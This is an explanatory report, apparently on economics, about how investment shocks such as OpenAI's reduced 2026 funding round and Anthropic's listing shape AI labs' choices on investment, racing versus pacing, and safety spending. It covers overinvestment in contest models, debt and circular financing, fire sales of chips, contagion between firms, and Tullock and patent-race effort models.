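# How investment shocks change strategic choices in AI races between firms and states

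## What an investment shock is and which choices it can change

In October 2026 OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion and lowered the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Technology shares were falling and some investors had reduced their commitments, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps*.

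An investment shock is a sudden, largely unexpected change in an AI developer's funds, its cost of capital (the return that investors or lenders demand), its expected returns, or how financially secure it looks to others. These shocks matter for AI safety and governance because a few companies, some backed by governments, are competing to build the most capable systems, which requires enormous spending on chips, electricity and researchers. A developer that suddenly has less money may build less, test less, or release a system sooner to bring in revenue. Its rivals may then change their plans even though their own finances have not changed.

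### Kinds of shock

Shocks can also be positive. Three weeks after OpenAI's setback, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $107.3 billion by listing on the stock market and selling further shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Strictly, only the unexpected part of such an event counts as a shock. Eight days before the pricing, the two sales were due to raise at most $90.4 billion, based on figures in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so the shock was roughly the additional $17 billion.

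An investment shock can be common, hitting all competitors at once, or firm-specific, hitting only one. October 2026 had examples of both. The Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology companies, lost 6.65 percent over the month, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 12 percent in one day after publishing its quarterly results, while investors welcomed Microsoft's, according to 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. In practice the two kinds overlap. CNA's *OpenAI slashes funding target by $10 billion amid tech rout, FT reports* says OpenAI wanted to close its round before Anthropic's listing partly because both companies were approaching similar investors. Money that goes to one of them is not available to the other.

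The length of a shock matters because computing power takes a long time to arrive. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A one-quarter scare therefore hardly affects the chips a lab is running now, though it may change the lab's orders for the following year. Nobody knows at the time how long a shock will last, so developers react to their guess.

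Predicting the reaction also requires knowing whether the shock changed the budget, the cost of capital or the prize. The budget is the money a developer can spend now, which OpenAI's smaller round changed. As an example of the cost of capital, the price of insurance against default by Oracle, which builds and rents out computing capacity, reached a record 325.45 basis points in October, or about $325,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. The prize is the profit or power a competitor expects from winning the race or holding the lead. For instance, the Democratic victory in the US midterm elections made some investors fear tougher AI regulation, which could shrink the winner's profits.

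A higher cost of capital reduces the present value of distant profits more than that of near ones, whereas a smaller prize reduces both by the same fraction. Suppose a lab expects a profit of $100 billion in ten years. If investors demand a return of 8 percent a year, that profit is worth 100/1.08¹⁰, or about $46 billion, today. If they demand 12 percent, it is worth about $32 billion, or 30 percent less. Shrinking the prize to $70 billion while the rate stayed at 8 percent would have the same effect. But for a profit due in two years, the higher rate would reduce the present value by only about 7 percent, while the smaller prize would still reduce it by 30 percent.

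A shock may also change only beliefs about who is weak. The news of OpenAI's lower target did not change how much money the company had that day, but a rival could take it as a sign that OpenAI would soon order fewer chips, a supplier could ask for payment up front, and a foreign government could revise its view of how secure the American lead was. A single event can also be a shock to both the budget and beliefs.

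### Three choices

An investment shock can change three choices. The first is how much to invest in chips, data centres and research staff. The second is how fast to develop new systems and deploy them to users. Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means holding capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. The third is how much to spend on safety, which includes testing systems before release, researching how to control them, and protecting them from theft and misuse. An extra month of testing also means a month of lost sales, a cost that doesn't appear in a safety budget.

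A lab can raise more money without improving its models faster, because it can use the extra chips to serve customers or to study the safety of the models it already has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models, and in November his company was raising record sums to buy computing power. The fundraising does not by itself contradict what he wrote. It is less clear whether a company can slow down for long while its rivals do not. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that Anthropic could not risk falling too far behind.

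The three choices draw on the same pool of computing power. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware adds that the company treats its computing power as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders do not know how much goes to safety research.

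A firm and a government will weigh these choices differently. The firm's owners collect the profit, and its creditors can bankrupt it, but people outside the firm bear much of the harm if a system goes badly wrong. So the firm has a clear reason to spend on preventing accidents that would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, and a weaker reason to spend on safety beyond that. A government has to count harm to its citizens more broadly. It also counts jobs, taxes and its position relative to other states, and it may tolerate a lab that loses money for years if a rival state would otherwise take the lead. A government therefore has reasons both to slow AI development and to speed it up.

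A state also has an economic reason to keep investment going, apart from the race. Spending on information technology accounted for almost half of recent US economic growth, according to *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026). When earlier investment booms ended, growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average. A finance ministry may therefore want investment to continue when shareholders would rather stop.

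Some firms also have goals other than profit. Asianet Newsable reported that a trust elects most of Anthropic's board and that the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through shares with no economic rights, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. But outside shareholders can sell their shares, and if that lowers the price, the company will raise less money from each new share it sells.

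### Who pays for frontier AI

For most of the boom, the money came from the profits of large technology companies, but these no longer cover the spending. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated a record $542.9 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and put $556.9 billion into capital spending, according to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). This was the first time in data going back to 2011 that spending exceeded the cash coming in. The spending is expected to continue, with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecasting a combined $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

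The stand-alone labs pay for much of what they do with outside equity, the money they raise by selling shares to investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion this way in March 2026, including $50 billion promised by Amazon. Of Amazon's share, $35 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, so postponing a listing can also delay the cash. Aldasoro and colleagues point to other drawbacks of equity: investors are willing to buy new shares only at certain times, and each sale dilutes the existing owners.

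The last source of funding is debt, which has grown fastest. Five large technology companies sold more than $370.7 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth of all such borrowing by creditworthy US companies, according to The Standard. Aldasoro and colleagues reported in January that private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and keep the loans on their own books, had over $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related firms. Debt makes a developer more sensitive to a bad year because lenders expect payment on fixed dates, while shareholders can wait for a return.

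In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that commits to buying the supplier's chips or computing power. As part of the March deal, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. Under a more elaborate arrangement with the chip company Broadcom, Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. The notes carry 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Disappointing sales would therefore make Anthropic's capital more expensive.

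States also pay, through subsidies and investment funds. A group of investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, was on course to be the largest participant in OpenAI's October round, and the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI in February, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

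### Fixed commitments

A developer's freedom to react to a shock depends on what it has already promised to pay. Anthropic has disclosed purchase commitments and leases of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of this was due within 12 months of September 30, 2026, roughly half by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate of about $17 billion a quarter, though its sales were still rising quickly.

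A fixed commitment is a sum the buyer owes whether or not it uses what it bought. Anthropic says of its contract with Google, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Not every headline figure is fully binding. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, about 80 percent of an earlier $518 billion total was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, while Anthropic could largely cancel a deal with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion at 90 days' notice.

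Suppose a lab has a budget of $100 billion and owes $70 billion of it under fixed contracts. A shock that removes $10 billion cuts the total budget by a tenth, but it cuts the money the lab can still allocate by a third, from $30 billion to $20 billion. Salaries, new orders and outside testing all have to come out of that remainder. The chips already under contract keep arriving, and the lab pays for them whether or not it uses them, so it has a strong incentive to keep them running. A negative shock could therefore leave the pace of development unchanged for a year or more while reducing spending on everything else. The lab can still choose what the chips compute. It could move some of them to safety research without spending more, but it would give up the training runs or sales they would have supported.

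### One shock, four developers

If investors and lenders everywhere became reluctant to fund AI for a year, Microsoft could carry on much as before, because it had $18.6 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter Amazon was $33.5 billion short, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion, by 王's figures. These three companies have profitable businesses and could return to surplus by building less. But Alphabet and Meta can no longer pay for data centres by cutting share buybacks. Murugaboopathy found that they spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026.

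A stand-alone lab has no older business to fall back on. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding shares given to staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A company with such losses must find outside money, live off what it raised earlier, or cut spending. Anthropic was far closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines even before its listing. Its weak point is its commitments. Credit agencies were reportedly likely to rate its debt as high-grade junk, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*, so it would pay more than Microsoft to borrow.

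Companies that build data centres with borrowed money and rent them out would probably be affected first. Private loans to AI-related firms run for 4.7 years on average, so a company whose data centre takes longer than that to pay for itself has to refinance at whatever rate lenders then charge. If it can't, the labs that rent from it can lose computing power even when they have plenty of cash themselves. Anthropic warned investors that if its partners' financing becomes unavailable or more expensive, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", as Khaleej Times reported.

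A fall in share prices may hardly matter to a state-backed lab, but a drop in oil revenue or a change of minister could be a severe shock. There is little evidence on this because few such labs publish accounts as detailed as those required of companies listed in the United States. The OpenAI round is consistent with the idea, though. The Emirati group was set to become the largest participant while other investors were reducing their shares, and in return OpenAI would gain an option to lease new computing capacity in the region.

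### Races, best responses and equilibria

A common shock can therefore change who is ahead, and how each competitor responds depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. In a race, several competitors want the same prize, and the reward depends on who is in front as well as on how well each one does. The leader is the competitor with the most advanced capabilities, and those behind it are followers. How well the word "race" fits AI depends on how much of the prize goes to the leader. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, an investment firm with about $1.5 billion in Anthropic, expects the vast majority of the value to go to "whoever is at the frontier". Figures from Menlo Ventures, another Anthropic investor, suggest that two companies can share the lead, at least for now. Anthropic and OpenAI together take 86 percent of what businesses spend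 on access to language models through software connections, with 55 percent going to Anthropic.

A best response is the choice that serves a competitor best, given what its rivals do. Say two labs compete for a prize worth 10, and each can race, at a cost of 2, or pace, at no cost. If both do the same thing, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins four times in five. If its rival paces, a lab can expect 5 from pacing and 8 − 2 = 6 from racing. If its rival races, it can expect 2 from pacing and 5 − 2 = 3 from racing. Racing is the best response in both cases.

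An equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing course alone. In this example, the equilibrium is for both labs to race. Each gets 3, though each would have got 5 from mutual pacing, so an equilibrium isn't necessarily good for anyone. These numbers are invented and leave out the chance of an accident. A shock would alter this calculation by changing the prize, the cost of racing, the odds, or what one lab believes about the other's position, and each lab would then have to work out its best response again.

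Real competitors are also less separate than the two labs in the example. Google owned 13.7 percent of Anthropic after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's figures. It also sold Anthropic computing power and offered rival models. If Anthropic ran short of money, Google would gain as a competitor but lose as a shareholder and supplier, so its best response would depend on which of those interests mattered most.

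## How competition for the lead makes AI financing fragile

An investment shock can come from outside the industry, for example when a central bank raises interest rates. It can also come from the race itself, if rivals borrow so much to build that an ordinary revenue shortfall causes a crisis. *The AI investment race* (Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models this second route. Rungcharoenkitkul is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an umbrella group for the world's central banks.

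In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions in the AI market. A firm that builds more capacity improves its chance of holding one, partly by reducing its rivals' chances. Each firm ignores this harm to its rivals, so together they build more than the technology's returns justify. Debt and circular financing let them build even more. If revenue then falls short of expectations, indebted firms have to sell specialised hardware when few others want it, and the falling prices deepen their losses.

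### Why rivals build too much

A textbook contest, much simpler than Rungcharoenkitkul's model, is enough to show the first step. Let K be the industry's total spending on capacity, R(K) the total revenue that this capacity earns, and s one firm's share of K. Suppose that one firm will win the whole market and that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of capacity. A firm's expected profit is then s × R(K) minus what it spends. If it spends one more dollar, its expected revenue rises by

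(1 − s) × R(K)/K + s × R′(K)

Here R(K)/K is the average revenue per dollar of capacity, and R′(K) is the revenue that one more dollar of capacity adds for the whole industry. When revenue grows more slowly than capacity, R(K)/K is higher than R′(K). The firm therefore gains more from its extra dollar than the industry does, and it can expect to take the difference from its rivals.

Suppose five equal firms earn total revenue of 20√K, in billions of dollars. Their combined profit is highest when K is 100, with revenue of 200 and profit of 100. At that point an extra dollar of capacity adds one dollar of revenue, so the industry gains nothing by spending it. But a single firm expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1, or $1.80, from the same dollar, with 80 cents of this coming from the other four. All five therefore keep building until K reaches 324. Revenue is then 360 and combined profit only 36, and no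 firm can do better by cutting back alone. Two firms would stop at 225, and a single firm at 100.

Economists at the BIS also used a contest model for the bank's annual report. They found that the AI sector's surplus (total payoffs minus investment costs) falls as competition drives up spending (Fortune, 2026). The surplus could turn negative under adverse scenarios, as Shivam reported in *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability*.

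### How large the excess is

Rungcharoenkitkul chose the race model's parameters to fit data from company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, firms in the model invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount. When demand is less elastic, they invest about three times the efficient amount.

When demand is less elastic, prices have to fall further before customers will buy a given amount of extra capacity. The extra capacity then adds little to the industry's revenue but still wins business from rivals, which widens the gap between the firm's gain and the industry's. The same is true of the textbook contest. In the example above, 1 percent more capacity lowers the price by about 0.5 percent, and five firms build 3.24 times the capacity that would maximise their joint profit. If the price fell by only 0.25 percent, the multiple would be about 2.6.

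The five largest hyperscalers, the technology companies that build most of the world's AI data centres, are set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026, according to BIS figures reported by Shivam. If the ratio of 1.5 applied to that sum, roughly $330 billion of it would be excess, and at a ratio of three the excess would be about $670 billion. The conversion is rough, and the range is wide because even better accounts of what firms have spent and owe would not show how customers will respond to prices in a market several times larger than today's.

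### Why larger booms end in deeper busts

Overbuilding also leaves less room for error. In the five-firm example, an industry that stopped at 100 would lose money only if revenue fell below half of what firms expected, while one that reached 324 would lose money if revenue fell more than 10 percent short. If revenue came in 30 percent below expectations, the smaller industry would still make a profit of 40, but the larger one would lose 72. The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul as saying, "The more capacity the sector builds, the higher the productivity bar it must clear". A larger boom is therefore more likely to fall short of expectations, and does more damage if that happens.

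Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that it would take between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional cumulative GDP growth by 2030 to justify current investment. Even the low end would be a large effect for one technology in a few years. But their method treats investment as a sign of the returns that firms expect, and in Rungcharoenkitkul's race model firms also invest to take business from each other. If that model is right, heavy spending is weaker evidence of future productivity than it looks.

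Revenue could also fall short of expectations even if the technology works. In a later paper, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (2026), Rungcharoenkitkul argues that very large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and lower consumers' share. AI developers might then not find enough customers to earn a return.

Some historical evidence links investment booms to busts. Investors poured money into American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the late 1990s, and each boom ended in a sharp correction, according to The Business Times. Such reversals in investment caused economy-wide recessions, according to the BIS's annual report, as cited in Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which successive booms and busts generally grow larger, because demand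 recovers quickly after a bust and attracts more investment. The paper compares its results with the collapse of AI funding in the 1980s, but resemblance to one episode is weak evidence for the model.

The size of the present boom depends on how one measures it. Rungcharoenkitkul found that, three years in, AI investment is on track to outgrow every earlier episode relative to its low point before the boom. It looked smaller relative to the economy in January, when Aldasoro and colleagues put it at about 1 percent of US GDP, half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dotcom boom. Of the booms they studied, the dotcom boom was followed by the largest slowdown, even though it was small relative to the economy. A boom's share of GDP is therefore a poor guide to the damage that follows. This doesn't contradict the race model, which concerns how much capacity firms build for one technology.

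### How debt and circular stakes enlarge the bet

A firm that overbuilds with its own cash loses money if demand is weak, but it has no lender to repay. Large technology companies used to carry much less debt than other firms, but that is changing. In *Building AI on credit*, Eren (2026) reports that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements now finance a rising share of AI capital spending.

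The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common off-balance-sheet arrangement. Investors set up a separate company to own a data centre, and that company borrows the money, often from private credit funds. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee some of the debt. The loan doesn't appear among the hyperscaler's own borrowings, but the hyperscaler is still committed to years of payments, which the separate company needs to service its debt.

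Competition gives firms a reason to borrow even when the investment is a poor bet. James Brander and Tracy Lewis partly explained why in a 1986 paper that Rungcharoenkitkul cites. A company's owners keep any gains above what it owes, while lenders bear the losses once the owners' money is gone. Suppose a data centre costs 100, of which the owners put in 40 and borrow 60, and it has an even chance of being worth 180 or 20. On average it is worth what it cost. But ignoring interest, the owners gain 80 if it succeeds and lose 40 if it fails, so on average they gain 20 at the lenders' expense.

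Lenders who foresaw this fragility would charge AI firms more, but in the private credit market they apparently don't. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI-related firms paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, while other borrowers paid 6.1. Share prices, meanwhile, implied exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the returns. However, lenders and shareholders could both be right, because a firm can have a small chance of enormous profits and an ordinary chance of default, and a lender receives only the agreed interest however well the firm does.

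Circular financing adds to what developers can borrow. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,246 AI firms and 972 investment relationships among them between 2021 and 2025. It classes a relationship as circular if the two firms also trade with each other. Such deals made up 16.1 percent of investments between AI firms by number and 46.4 percent by value. The share by value overstates how much trading partners invested, because it counts the whole funding round even if only one of several investors was a trading partner.

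In 64 percent of the circular relationships, the investor was also the supplier. Suppliers of computing power have good reason to invest in their customers, because they can see how heavily a customer uses that power and how fast the customer is growing, which outside lenders often can't. But a supplier also wants to sell more, so it may fund a customer that outside investors would turn down. If a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on chips, the chip company reports $10 billion of sales, although no money has come from anyone who uses AI. Outsiders may also struggle to tell how much of a boom depends on such deals. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS's annual report says that firms often disclose the terms poorly and that the same asset could serve as security for more than one loan.

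### Why early commitment makes a bust more likely

A cautious firm would wait to see how much demand there is before building. Suppose it will need two data centres if demand is strong and one if demand is weak, and will know which in a year. If it waits, it can build the right number, but a rival that builds two now may have won the customers by then. Each firm therefore builds two now, and if demand is weak, each has one it doesn't need.

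Firms that build early also need more outside money, because they build before the revenue arrives. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the race to commit early through debt and circular financing makes a bust more likely. A firm that paid only from its own profits would be safer but would risk losing its place in the race. Competition therefore rewards more fragile financing, at least until revenue falls short of expectations.

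Even a small disappointment could disrupt financing if investors change their minds. According to TechNode Global, Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, said the race could slow if investors lost confidence in it and financing costs rose. Firms that needed to refinance would then be in trouble before anyone knew how strong demand would eventually be.

### Fire sales of specialised hardware

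A fire sale is a forced sale of an asset for less than it would be worth to a buyer who could use it well and had time to raise the money. In a 1992 paper that Rungcharoenkitkul also cites, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why specialised assets are prone to fire sales. The firms that could use them best are in the same industry as the seller, so they are probably short of money at the same time. An airline in trouble during a travel slump has to sell its planes to other airlines in the same slump, or to outsiders who will pay less.

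Debt makes the forced sales larger. Suppose a firm has chips worth 100 and debt of 60, and its lender requires the debt to stay at or below 60 percent of the chips' value. If chip prices fall by 10 percent, the chips are worth 90 and the firm can owe at most 54. It has to sell chips worth 15, rather than 6, because selling them also reduces the collateral. It then owes 45 against chips worth 75. A firm that had borrowed 30, under a limit of 30 percent, would have to sell only about 4. Each sale pushes prices down further and can force the next firm to sell. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, too, the losses from fire sales grow with debt.

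AI chips may be especially poor collateral because they age quickly. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. After three years, a company using a six-year schedule still values a chip at half its purchase price, even if newer chips have made it nearly worthless. The lifespan estimate is disputable because old chips can still earn money when computing power is scarce. But a bust would end that scarcity just when lenders were trying to sell the chips.

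The short life of chips also affects who benefits after a crash. When telecoms companies failed in 2001, new entrants could buy long-lived assets cheaply. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that surplus AI chips will not give new competitors the same opening. Buildings and power connections last longer, but by a rule of thumb that Aldasoro and colleagues use, the building accounts for only about a quarter of spending on a new data centre. A follower trying to catch up might therefore get a cheap building but still have to buy new chips.

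### How one failure spreads

Fire sales hurt even firms that have no dealings with the one that failed. Stress can also spread through direct financial ties, and Rungcharoenkitkul's network analysis finds that it could cascade from one firm to others along chains of these ties.

Anthropic's known deals show how losses could spread from one company to another, though Anthropic had ample cash in late 2026 and this is not a forecast. If Anthropic stopped paying its bills, Google would lose as both supplier and shareholder, but it could probably absorb the losses with profits from its other businesses. A smaller company that had borrowed to build a data centre for Anthropic might not be able to. If it defaulted, its lenders could seize the chips and sell them, which would lower the value of the chips securing other loans. The lenders who made those other loans might then refuse to refinance a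 data centre that served OpenAI, and OpenAI could lose computing power because its competitor had failed.

One lab's failure can spread further when debt is concentrated in fewer labs. For example, a cloud company that can survive a loss of 20 will carry on if five labs owe it 10 each and one fails. If a single lab owes it 50, that lab's failure bankrupts the cloud company, whose own lenders and suppliers then take losses. Rungcharoenkitkul likewise finds that a single failure is more likely to spread in a more concentrated network.

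Having many customers offers less protection against a common shock. If AI revenue disappointed everywhere and all five labs failed, the cloud company would still lose 50. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in 2015 that a densely connected financial network can absorb small shocks well but spread large ones more widely.

It is unclear whether such a cascade would reach the banks. A stress test published by Chicago Booth suggests that losses on AI financing could reach $140 billion, with investors outside the regulated banking system taking most of the first losses. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate, partly because AI-related loans made up only about 5 percent of the average private credit fund's lending. But they expected private credit to AI firms to reach between $300 billion and $600 billion by 2030.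 Debt stress at Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave in 2026 suggests that the AI industry could suffer badly without a general banking crisis. A government might also rescue a developer before its failure spread.

### What the efficiency benchmark leaves out

The finding that firms invest 1.5 times too much depends on what counts as a benefit or a cost. Rungcharoenkitkul compares investment with the technology's economic returns and does not include the harm from a catastrophe. If extra spending brings dangerous systems closer before anyone can control them, the efficient amount is lower and the excess is larger. More rivals could make this worse. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model in which each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter the race. Spending on safety research would instead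 reduce the danger, so whether firms invest too much also depends on how they divide the money between speed and safety.

National security could raise the efficient amount of investment. A government may value having the leading lab on its own territory far more than the lab's shareholders do, so some spending that looks excessive may be worthwhile to the government. But much of that value comes from being ahead of another state. If both states spend more and neither gains ground, they overspend as the firms did, on a larger scale.

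The main economic argument for more investment is that developers capture only part of what AI is worth. Fortune reports that the BIS, in its annual report, acknowledges studies in which AI saved workers 20 to 50 percent of their time on particular tasks, and subscription prices need not reflect all of that value. Researchers at one firm also learn from another's discoveries. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed in 1992 that firms do too much research when they mainly take business from each other, and too little when later innovators benefit from their work without paying. In the five-firm example, the last dollar of capacity adds only about 56 cents of revenue. If it also brought 44 cents of benefits to people who paid nothing for them, the industry would be building the right amount.

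Those 44 cents would not help a developer repay its loans. Investment could be efficient for society and still leave firms unable to service their debt, leading to the same forced sales and failures. The wider benefits also may not be large. Aldasoro and colleagues found little evidence that past investment booms, even those driven by new technology, raised growth over the following five years, though five years may be too short to see the full effect of a railway or the internet.

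## How rivals adjust their effort when a leader's funding changes

A shock to one firm's funding also changes how hard its rivals try. If a leading lab's capital becomes more expensive, a follower may speed up because it has a better chance of winning, or slow down because it no longer has to work so hard to keep up. Economists have found both reactions in models of contests and patent races, in which firms compete to make an invention first. Most of these models leave out lenders and share prices, so applying them to an investment shock means deciding which part of the model the shock changes.

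### A contest between two firms

Suppose two firms, i and j, compete for a prize V. Firm i makes an effort xᵢ, which could stand for the computing power and research it puts into the race, at a cost of cᵢ per unit. Its chance of winning is its share of the total effort, xᵢ/(xᵢ + xⱼ), as in the earlier contest over capacity. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) use it in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* to study two players with different costs who fight several such battles at once.

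Firm i's expected profit is

V × xᵢ/(xᵢ + xⱼ) − cᵢ × xᵢ

The firm gains by adding effort as long as the next unit raises its expected winnings by more than the unit costs. At its best response the two are equal:

V × xⱼ/(xᵢ + xⱼ)² = cᵢ

Firm j's best response satisfies the same condition with i and j swapped. Dividing one condition by the other gives xᵢ/xⱼ = cⱼ/cᵢ, so a firm with half its rival's costs makes twice the effort. Adding the conditions shows that total effort is V/(cᵢ + cⱼ). Firm i's equilibrium effort is therefore

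xᵢ = V × cⱼ/(cᵢ + cⱼ)²

If the prize V is 100 and a unit of effort costs each firm 1, both make an effort of 25. If one firm's cost doubles, its effort falls to 11.1 and its rival's falls to 22.2. The rival cuts back because it is now well ahead, and at an effort of 25 its last dollar would add only about 85 cents to its expected winnings.

Now suppose the firms have unequal costs. Neither starts closer to the finish in this contest, so the leader is the firm with the lower costs. If the leader's cost is 1 and the follower's is 2, their efforts are 22.2 and 11.1. If the leader's cost then doubles, both make an effort of 12.5. The leader cuts its effort sharply, but the follower increases its own because it now has an even chance of winning and each unit of effort improves its odds by more. Total effort still falls, from 33.3 to 25.

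In general, as the leader's cost rises, the follower increases its effort until their costs are equal, then reduces it if the leader's cost rises further. If the leader's cost went from 1 to 4, the follower's effort would return to its starting level of 11.1, but the follower would now be the favourite.

### Comparing five cases

The table starts from a leader with a cost of 1 and a follower with a cost of 2, competing for a prize of 100.

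| Shock | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Each firm's spending | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 67% |
| Leader's cost doubles | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50% |
| Both costs double | 11.1 | 5.6 | 22.2 | 67% |
| Prize halves | 11.1 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 67% |
| Follower's cost halves | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

Doubling both firms' costs has the same effect on effort as halving the prize. Both firms go half as fast, and their odds of winning stay the same. Spending halves when the prize does, but when costs double, the firms spend as much as before and get half as much for it. Someone who watched only the firms' budgets would therefore miss the slowdown caused by higher costs.

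A windfall that halves the follower's cost makes the race even, and both firms speed up. If a larger windfall cut the follower's cost from 2 to 0.5, its effort would rise to 44.4, but the old leader's would be 22.2, the same as before the windfall. So when one firm gains or loses funding, its rival speeds up if the gap between them narrows and slows down if it widens.

A cash gift that didn't change the cost of the next unit of effort would have no effect here unless a lack of cash had been limiting the follower's effort. For example, if the follower could spend only 10, enough for an effort of 5, the leader's best response would be an effort of 17.4. Removing the spending limit would raise the follower's effort to 11.1 and the leader's to 22.2.

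By the same reasoning, a shock that moderately limits the leader's budget can increase the follower's effort, while one that nearly eliminates the budget reduces it. If the leader could spend only 10, the follower would raise its effort from 11.1 to 12.4. If the leader could spend only 2, the follower would cut its effort to 8, because that would be enough to win four times in five.

Most financing shocks are much smaller than a doubling of costs. If a lab borrows to buy a chip and repays the loan over five years, a rise in its interest rate from 8 to 12 percent adds about 11 percent to each annual payment. If the leader's whole cost of effort rose by 11 percent, its effort would fall by about 7 percent and the follower's would rise by about 3 percent. The rival would respond even less if luck mattered more. For example, if the chance of winning depended on the square root of each firm's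 effort, doubling one of two equal firms' costs would cut its rival's effort by 3 percent instead of 11.

OpenAI's smaller funding round in October 2026 shows how hard the rule is to apply. Anthropic had a larger share of business spending on model access than OpenAI, so by that measure OpenAI was the follower, and its setback made the race less even. If only these two firms had been competing, Anthropic would have eased off. But Google was competing with both, and the same setback would have narrowed the gap for a firm that was behind OpenAI.

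### Paying up front or as the race goes on

The contest has no dates in it. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, added them by assuming that a firm's spending determines how soon it is likely to make a discovery. Let hᵢ be the rate at which firm i's discovery arrives and H the total for all firms. The chance that firm i has won by time t is then

(hᵢ/H) × (1 − e^(−Ht))

Here hᵢ/H is the firm's share of the total, as in the contest, and the other factor is the chance that anyone has made the discovery by then. In Loury's model, firms pay for their research upfront. With more rivals, each firm invests less, but someone makes the discovery sooner because more firms are trying.

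Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed Loury's model so that firms pay running costs until someone wins, in addition to a fixed sum at the start. More rivalry then makes each firm work harder, the opposite of Loury's result. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a place in the unfinished race is worth 30 against a fast rival but 50 against a slow one. Finishing today would gain a firm 70 against the fast rival but only 50 against the slow one, so it has more reason to hurry when its rival is fast. Extra speed also costs less in total against a fast rival, because the race is likely to end sooner.

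The timing of payment can therefore reverse a follower's response to a shock. In the simple contest, a follower speeds up when a leader with much lower costs has to slow down. In Lee and Wilde's model, the follower slows down too, because it is under less pressure to hurry.

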